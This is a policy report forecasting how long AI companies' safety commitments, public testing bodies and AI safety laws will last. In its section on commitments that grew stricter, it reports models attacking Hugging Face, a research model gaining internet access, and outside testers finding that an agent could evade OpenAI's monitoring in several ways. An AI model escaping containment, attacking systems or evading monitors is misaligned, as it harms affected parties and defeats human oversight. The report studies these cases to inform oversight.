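Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that the company had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk each model added. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks it is better to drop a promise openly than to break it silently. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also point out that Anthropic could have fairly cheaply promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its new safety goals.

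Smaller changes are easier to miss. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and at least three of them loosened part of it. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to stop. Some revisions tightened the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports.

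California's SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause promise, and the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and its better-known policy remains voluntary. A forecaster who saves copies of company frameworks on 1 January 2027 should save both the legally required documents and the voluntary ones.

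### OpenAI's exception for rivals and its promise of computing power

OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025, published ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

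These conditions are stricter than they first appear, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so others can check it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. The same revision removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the risks the framework tracks.

OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power was simpler. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing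 people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share.

Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, it would have lost value quickly, because it was a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the whole amount promised would have equalled less than 1% of the company's total three years later. A promise of a share of each year's computing power would have grown with that total.

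### Teams that split up and researchers who lost their jobs

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In October 2024, it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. According to the newsletter Platformer, the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, about 16 months after creating it. In both cases, staff moved to other teams.

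OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, is a harder case. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described the move as part of a restructuring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered the story and a day later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

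Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Under the successor rule, the team's work has formally survived. Its practical effect depends on whether anyone still has the time to compare risks across subjects and the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's next decision about whether to delay a release might show this, but its organisation chart can't.

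In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Associated Press that an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

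Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A ruling by a court or regulator would be better evidence than either side's statement. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about raising problems, as the three said they feared. That would weaken a safety team without changing its budget or headcount.

### Promises that became stricter

Some of the strongest safety measures any AI company has taken came in the same months. In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

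In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described what it had changed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually try to find weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

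METR's work gives some outside evidence on these controls. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They reported in October that an agent could avoid monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other outsiders can't fully check that conclusion.

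On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help develop later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no security incident prompted the delay.

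News reports differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Lotz describes a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The difference matters for scoring forecasts because a company can delay training one model while still selling others.

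### Is competition the real cause?

Many people who follow these companies would say that competition weakens safety promises and that quiet years have little effect. On this view, a company loosens its rules when a rival is catching up, investors want growth or a stock market listing is approaching.

The companies' words support this more clearly than the dates do. Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's exception both refer to rivals. Neither company argued, as the NASA shuttle review committee did, that a lack of accidents had made its rules unnecessary.

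| Date | Change | Direction | Recent alarm | Commercial events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | Looser | None | Launch of GPT-4o the same week |
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles its testing interval and widens its exception | Looser | None | Launch of an upgraded Claude model a week later |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its exception for rivals | Looser | None | $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier |
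| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its stricter security standard, then applies it | Both | None | Launch of Claude Opus 4 the same month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | None | $30 billion funding round 12 days earlier |
| July 2026 | OpenAI splits up its preparedness work | Disputed | Hugging Face attack | Preparing for a stock market listing |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training, then its most advanced training | Tighter | Hugging Face attack, then a model reaching the internet | Preparing for a stock market listing |
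| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Tighter | No incident, but protests and public criticism | Stock market listing less than two weeks earlier |

Every loosening came close to a launch or a funding round, but this is weak evidence that competition was the cause. If launches, funding rounds and large deals together happen once a month, every date is within about two weeks of one. No clear loosening came soon after an alarm, but there were few alarms between early 2024 and early 2026. Those years were both quiet and competitive, so we can't tell from them whether quiet or competition explains the loosening.

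The second half of 2026 is more informative because commercial pressure was at least as strong as before, with one company going public and another preparing to, yet most of the changes made the rules stricter. The obvious difference was that models had escaped their tests and people were alarmed. Competition may therefore steadily push companies towards looser rules, while alarm counteracts this for a time. The preparedness reorganisation fits this explanation less well, because it came only weeks after the attack and the company reportedly described it as streamlining before a listing.

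Going public doesn't always weaken safety either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay. That is only one day's trading, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but it is some evidence that markets don't always punish caution. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this argument, because it justifies building the technology he warns about. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's.

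Quiet years can also weaken safety commitments through politics. Anthropic's second reason for dropping its promise was that governments had lost interest in safety rules that would bind every company. If another few quiet years have the same effect, any company that chooses to be cautious will again be at a disadvantage to competitors that don't.

As a rough illustration, suppose competition gives a promise a 15% chance of weakening in a normal year, and a serious alarm halves that chance for the year. The promise then has a 53% chance of surviving five years intact if there are two alarms, and a 44% chance if there are none. On these invented numbers, competition weakens promises more than the absence of alarms does. A better test would be to date every revision by all 12 companies with frameworks, have reviewers who can't see the dates judge whether each one loosened or tightened the rules,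 and then compare how often rules were loosened in months with and without a recent alarm.

### When a testing budget grows and coverage shrinks

A company's testing budget can grow and still cover a smaller share of the tests it needs, because the work increases with the number of models, the number of dangers and the length of the tasks models can do. Suppose a company can pay for all the tests it needs today. If it doubles its budget over five years but releases three times as many models, each needing twice as much testing, it will have six times the work and be able to pay for only a third of it.

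Testing time can also run short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, compared with several months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

That reply could be correct. In the example above, the company could again do all the necessary testing if automation cut the cost of each test by two-thirds. Anthropic has some evidence that automation can do this kind of work well. It set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October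 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

Anthropic itself judged the result, and the task suits automation because a computer can quickly tell whether an attempt got past the filter. Testing whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help is much harder to automate, since people have to do the laboratory work. An automated tester may also share blind spots with the model it tests. Forecasters should therefore assume a lower cost per test only if a company has compared automated and human results on the same problem, not if it has only reported running more tests.

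### Yearly rates for company commitments

The record is long enough for rough hazard rates if the forecaster calculates them separately for different kinds of promise.

Promises to pause regardless of what rivals do have the worst record. The four companies in the Safety Index's finding had published frameworks for about 8.5 company-years by the index's cut-off date, and all four had weakened or dropped such a promise. That is 0.47 changes per company-year, or about a 37% chance in any one year. The true rate for these four is higher, because the 8.5 company-years include time after the promises had been weakened or dropped. But the index did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which also have frameworks, and including them might lower the rate. The rate is a reasonable starting point for Anthropic's new 14-day wait, which is similar in that it delays Anthropic while rivals may press ahead.

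The model question on company promises sets a lower bar, requiring a test before release and a specific safeguard for every danger on the original list. OpenAI would have failed it in April 2025 by removing persuasion from its list. Anthropic would have failed in February 2026, when, as Williams and Freund note, it removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. If Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dropped none, there were two failures in a little over nine company-years, or about a 19% chance of failure per company each year.

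OpenAI has the clearest record on safety teams. Its Superalignment, Mission Alignment and preparedness teams existed for a combined total of about 5.4 years, and two of them ended, which implies about a 31% chance that a team ends in a given year. If the preparedness team also ended, the rate is higher. But people know about these teams partly because OpenAI broke them up, and some of their work continued elsewhere, so the forecast range should extend well below 31%.

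None of the five main companies has entirely withdrawn its framework in about 12 company-years. By the rule of three, that record alone is consistent with a withdrawal rate as high as 25% a year. A much lower rate is more plausible because California law requires companies to publish their frameworks. The 1% to 4% range for repeal of a state law is a reasonable estimate to use instead.

| Commitment | Yearly hazard rate in a quiet spell | Chance of lasting five years |
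|---|---|---|
| A published framework of some kind | 1–4% | 82–95% |
| A test and a specific safeguard for every danger first listed | 10–25% | 24–59% |
| A safety team with its resources and authority | 10–30% | 17–59% |
| A promise to pause whatever rivals do | 30–50% | 3–17% |

These rates come mostly from years without a major incident, so they need no large adjustment for quiet. They could be too high for promises that have already survived several revisions, since companies tend to drop the most expensive promises first, or too low if stronger models make the remaining safeguards cost much more. Companies copy one another's frameworks, so a forecaster shouldn't treat five companies as independent cases.

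## Forecasting public testing bodies and AI safety laws

Public bodies and laws should be harder to undo than company promises because more people have to agree. But some depend on a single minister, and others can stop working without anyone deciding to end them.

### Three public bodies and who can cut them

CAISI is the smallest of the three main public bodies that test or supervise frontier models. Congress has given it around $10 million a year in dedicated funding, and it has dozens of staff. No statute establishes it, so the commerce secretary can change its work, rename it or close it, while Congress votes only on its funding. In January 2025 the administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had no statute of its own.

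Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 ministers promised to make it an independent body by law, but it still has no statute and remains part of a government department. The government's next spending review, planned for 2027, will shape the institute's budget for much of the period to 2031.

The European AI Office has more than 125 staff and belongs to the European Commission, which created it by its own decision in January 2024. The Commission could move those staff to other work without a vote. It would still be responsible for supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states together can amend. The EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027.

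| Body | Legal basis | What officials can do without a legislative vote |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Executive decision | Close it, change its mandate or move its staff |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Executive decision | Close it, change its mandate or cut its share of the department's budget |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | Move its staff or set easier priorities, but not end its duties |

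With inflation at 3% a year, a frozen budget takes almost ten years to lose a quarter of its value, so CAISI would fail the 25% limit in the model question only if its budget were cut in dollar terms. The limit on spending per frontier model is easier to break. Between 2027 and 2031, a frozen budget would fall by more than half per model, after inflation, if the number of new models grew by more than about 15% a year.

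### How legislators have already delayed and narrowed AI laws

The largest delay so far is in Europe. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, saying that technical standards were late, many countries had not yet chosen their enforcement authorities, and companies needed simpler rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, kept their original dates.

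Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators first delayed it to June 2026 because they couldn't agree on changes, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Governor Jared Polis and business groups had objected to the original law's cost and complexity from the beginning.

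New York narrowed its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated the maximums down to $1 million and $3 million, and presented the final law as matching California's.

These cases are an imperfect guide to catastrophic-risk laws. The European and Colorado rules covered thousands of ordinary businesses, so they had many more opponents than a law covering a handful of frontier developers. But both sets of rules were changed before their main duties took effect, so the changes can't have been a response to how the rules worked in practice.

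### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Republican leaders tried again with the annual defence bill but dropped the idea in December, days before President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

The administration then set out what it wanted from Congress. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* summarises the White House's argument that state laws can impose "undue burdens" and that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states would keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children.

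The White House has also stopped a state bill without going to court. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. His win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on this issue and still be elected, though one election is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI.

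Officials in these cases cited cost, competition, late standards and conflicting state rules. None gave a lack of AI disasters as their main reason. That is some evidence against the simple theory that legislators see a clean record and decide the danger has passed. Quiet could still have contributed by leaving supporters of the rules without an urgent argument against those complaints. The federal proposals of 2026, which came after alarms, were stricter than anything Congress had seriously considered in 2025.

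### What would expire under the June draft

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give four things the same lifespan of three years from enactment:

- CAISI's basis in law, including its power to collect fees
- the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents
- the duty to hire licensed outside auditors
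- the ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models

The large developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors, so those duties would be fully in force for only about two of the three years. Audits would be due every six months, which would leave time for about four before the requirement ended.

Whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it covers people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be fewer violations to report once the framework and audit duties expired. The draft would also extend the law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal year 2035, Roll Call reported, so that programme would outlast the AI safety duties by several years.

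CAISI's section comes from an older bipartisan bill to give the centre a permanent place in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but in the June version the section would expire after three years. CAISI might survive the expiry, since it exists now without a statute, but an official who wanted to close it could argue that Congress had meant it to end. The draft authorises $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's recent funding. It would also let CAISI charge auditors and large developers fees and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. This power would be a useful protection in a quiet spell, but it would expire with the rest of the section.

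Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the ban on state laws.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same effort. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems a week before the bill was introduced. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week".

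The attack gave the sponsors an argument for the bill, but it can't explain most of the bill's contents. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the June draft, according to a press release archived on Capitol Releases. This fits Birkland's finding that a sudden event has more effect when someone already has a proposal ready.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and audit duties | End after three years | No expiry |
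| Ban on state laws | Ends after three years; covers model development in general | No expiry; covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| CAISI | Three-year legal basis | Not mentioned; a new under secretary of commerce runs the system |
| Money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | No authorised sum; a registration fee |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders of up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
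| Whistleblower protection | No expiry | None, but state protections are outside the ban |

The same press release quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though with some flaws to fix. The duties in the bill that went to the U.S. House of Representatives are more durable than those in the June draft, because opponents would have to pass a new law to remove them. But the bill's funding is less secure. The registration fee only has to cover the cost of registration, so the licensing of auditors, the review of incident reports and everything else would depend on yearly appropriations.

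The bill's duties could also weaken in several ways without any change to its text. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. That duty starts one year after the under secretary first licenses an organisation able to do the work, so it never starts if the under secretary never issues a licence. The delays under the Dodd-Frank Act suggest this is a realistic danger. A separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework doesn't depend on a licence.

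Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. After several quiet years, the benefits would be obvious and assessors might lower their estimates of the risk, so the same safeguards could pass more easily. The under secretary could also raise the size thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power.

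The emergency power is the strongest new provision. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day. Each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds, so no other federal official could act on them if the secretary were unwilling to use the power.

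### If the federal duties and the override end at different times

Under either version, the ban on state laws would start on the day of enactment, up to a year before developers had to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Developers would immediately have to publish a safety report with each new model, and they would have to report incidents once the government had set up a system to receive them. But if the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, Illinois's audit duty, due to begin in January 2028, would probably never take effect, and the first federal audit might not start until July 2028.

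The FRONTIER Act bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, which leaves some doubt about whether California could still enforce SB 53. California could argue that the law's existing duties are not new, and companies would surely argue that they are. A court might take years to decide.

If the June draft became law before the end of 2028, its three-year limit would run out before the end of 2031. What happened next would depend on which parts Congress had renewed.

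| Still in force | Who could require frontier safety work |
|---|---|
| Federal duties and the ban on state laws | The federal government, plus state attorneys general who opt in |
| Federal duties only | The federal government and the states |
| Neither | The states, once they had rebuilt their enforcement |
| The ban on state laws only | Almost nobody |

If both expired together, the state laws would probably come back into force without new votes. The Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that Congress's 1878 repeal of the national bankruptcy law let a state insolvency law operate again without being passed a second time. But the revived laws' effect would depend on the offices enforcing them. After three idle years, New York's new oversight office might have no staff left, and no state would have recent experience of reading a frontier developer's risk assessment.

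The worst outcome is a ban on state laws with no working federal duties. The June draft has a separate expiry clause for each part, so Congress could renew the ban and let the duties expire. If Congress had a 60% chance of renewing each part and decided them independently, the chance of this outcome would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. In practice, negotiators would probably trade renewal of one for renewal of the other, which makes this outcome less likely.

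The FRONTIER Act could reach nearly the same result without an expiry date. Its ban on state laws needs no budget, because any company that a state takes to court can use the ban as a defence, but audits and incident reviews need staff. If the funding disappeared, the ban would still block state laws, while the federal duties would remain law without the federal staff to enforce them. The bill's one partial remedy is that state attorneys general who opt in could sue under the federal rules even if federal prosecutors did nothing.

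### Where the bills stand after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

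*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers.

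The main proposals in both chambers now combine safety duties with some limit on state laws. This makes a trade of that kind more likely, and a ban on state laws without safety duties, like the one proposed in 2025, less likely. It doesn't make either likely in any given year. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and these proposals have to satisfy senators who have already spent months disagreeing. Trahan said in another release on Capitol Releases that Congress was in "a race against the clock" and had to act before the next major incident. If 2027 is quiet, the pressure to pass a bill may fade with time.

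### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 led to no known public case or settlement in its first 11 months. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

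The dispute shows how hard such a case could be. A developer writes its own framework and can use any vague wording in it as a defence. Prosecutors would have to prove what the wording meant and then what the company did, mostly from documents the company holds.

New York City has a longer record with a different AI law. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission a yearly bias audit of software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. The law had not changed, but the city mostly waited for complaints, and the people affected usually had no way of knowing that software had rejected them.

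California has far fewer companies to watch, and journalists follow all of them closely. But the state also relies on outsiders to notice violations, and a skipped safety test leaves even fewer signs than a biased hiring tool. In a quiet period, there would be no victims to complain and fewer reporters asking questions.

The lack of fines in Europe is not yet much evidence of weak enforcement. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only a few months, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under its other recent technology laws, the Commission took longer than that to issue a first fine, about 13 months after the main duties began for the Digital Markets Act and about 28 months for the Digital Services Act. A similar pace would put the first AI Act fine between September 2027 and the end of 2028. If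 2029 begins with no fine and no formal investigation, a forecaster should start to treat their absence as evidence of weak enforcement.

Meta is a particularly useful company to watch because it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of its main rivals signed at least in part. The Commission can assess those rivals against the code, but it has to judge Meta directly against the Act. Whether it does so will be better evidence of how the Act is enforced than several friendly meetings with companies that signed.

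### Separate rates for four kinds of failure

A single survival rate for "AI safety law" would hide large differences in how such laws are likely to fail. These estimates assume a quiet spell from 2027 to 2031. They are judgements, made by adjusting the historical rates for agencies and laws to account for the cases above.

**Repeal.** The lower part of the historical range is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a state legislature will repeal or gut its own frontier law, since few companies have to comply and most already do. Displacement by federal law is a larger risk. Congress twice failed to pass such a law in 2025, but leaders in both chambers now want some version of it. Most versions would replace state duties with federal ones, so displacement without an equivalent is much less likely. CAISI is more likely to be abolished than Britain's testing body because a new president takes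 office in January 2029, when CAISI will be about five years old, the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found agencies most at risk.

**Lapse.** This applies only if Congress passes a law with an expiry date. Companies would have a reason to want that law renewed on time, because three state laws would take effect again the day it expired. The chemical security programme lacked this advantage when it came up for renewal.

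**Underfunding.** CAISI is more likely to fall behind the number of new models than to have its budget cut deeply. The range below covers both limits in the model question. The range could be too pessimistic if Congress provides close to the $100 million in the June draft.

California hasn't yet shown that it will enforce SB 53, so a useful forecast estimates the chance that enforcement begins. If the chance of a first case, settlement or confirmed investigation is 10% to 20% a year, the chance of none in five years is 33% to 59% (0.8<sup>5</sup> to 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

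| Failure | Rate | Chance of avoiding it for five years |
|---|---|---|
| A state repeals or guts its own frontier law | 1–3% a year | 86–95% |
| Congress displaces the state laws in any form | 8–15% a year | 44–66% |
| Congress displaces them with no equivalent federal duty | 2–5% a year | 77–90% |
| CAISI closes with no successor | 3–6% a year | 73–86% |
| Britain's institute closes with no successor | 2–4% a year | 82–90% |
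| A federal law with a three-year limit lapses | 20–35% at the renewal date | 65–80%, with one renewal |
| CAISI breaks either spending limit | 8–18% a year | 37–66% |
| California takes no public enforcement action under SB 53 | 33–59% over five years | 41–67% |

These failures are not independent, so multiplying the numbers in the last column would give an answer that is too low. An administration that wanted to weaken AI oversight might cut CAISI's budget, leave auditors unlicensed and push Congress to override the states, all in the same year.

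## Choosing arrangements that make commitments last

People who draft a safety commitment can decide who has to act before it ends, who pays for it, and who would notice if it stopped working, though they can't control elections, rivals or the news. Other industries have used most of the available arrangements for decades, so there is evidence on how each one helps and how it fails.

### A basis in statute

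In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a panel of officials and private experts to investigate major hacks. It started work in 2022 and was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents under an act of Congress.

*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) is an insider's account by Jeff Greene, who led the team that drafted the order and later sat on the board. The board completed three reviews. In the most important one, from 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into senior officials' email. Microsoft's chief executive then told the whole company to put security ahead of other priorities.

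The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies, when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The acting homeland security secretary immediately ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and the investigation stopped. The order that created the board stayed in force, but by September 2025 nobody had appointed new members.

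The same memo removed members from committees that Congress had required by law, a move criticized in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). But the statutes did protect the committees themselves. When the department announced two months later that it would abolish several committees, it chose "discretionary" ones, which no law required. The list in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) includes the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

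The NTSB has had a similar experience. The White House dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House dismissed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, alleging drinking at work and harassment, which Inman denies. That left the board with three members, but it still had more than 1,000 investigations under way.

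| | CSRB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Members | Officials and private experts with other jobs | Five full-time members, confirmed by the Senate |
| Power to demand evidence | None | Subpoenas |
| Work between major disasters | None required | Smaller accidents, trends, training and checks on past recommendations |
| Since January 2025 | All members dismissed, one investigation abandoned | Two members dismissed, investigations continued |

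DHS asked Congress for a statute in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress didn't pass one. The CSRB also had other weaknesses. During the Salt Typhoon investigation, some telecoms companies refused to share details with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, because the board seemed to be part of the agency. Greene thinks the link to CISA was perhaps the designers' biggest mistake. According to Government Executive (2025), board member Dmitri Alperovitch told a conference that the board could not last in that form and needed subpoena power.

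Two bills from late 2026 are new attempts at this, and they include AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a five-member board with subpoena power and its own engineers (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would investigate near misses as well as successful attacks, and would not assign legal blame. In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

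A statute is most useful for a government body such as CAISI or an incident investigator. It should specify the body's work, or officials could keep the name and change what the body does. It should also give the staff regular duties, because a quiet spell could leave an AI investigator with nothing to investigate for years. Greene points out that few organisations can keep a skilled team idle until the next disaster.

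### What the removal ruling changes

Until June 2026, Congress could also try to protect the leaders of independent agencies from dismissal. Then, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without showing cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history.

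The ruling concerns officials with executive power, such as the power to write binding rules or sue companies. On 31 October 2026 a federal district court held that NTSB members exercise executive power too, and dismissed Brown's challenge to his removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The ruling may therefore cover even a body that only investigates, though a higher court could disagree. Until one does, the five-year terms in Markey's bill would offer little protection, because a new president could replace all five members at once.

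The ruling doesn't affect CAISI, because its director never had this protection. It matters more to anyone who hoped to put AI oversight in an independent federal commission. Such a commission would still spread decisions among several people, but it would no longer keep those decisions out of the president's control.

Congress can still require Senate approval of nominees, a minimum number of members for a decision (a quorum), or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures can slow an agency or stop it from acting. If a five-member safety board needs three members to open an investigation, a president can block new investigations by dismissing three members, without changing the statute. A safer law would let career staff open investigations and publish facts without a quorum, and require a supermajority only to end an investigation early or weaken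 a standard.

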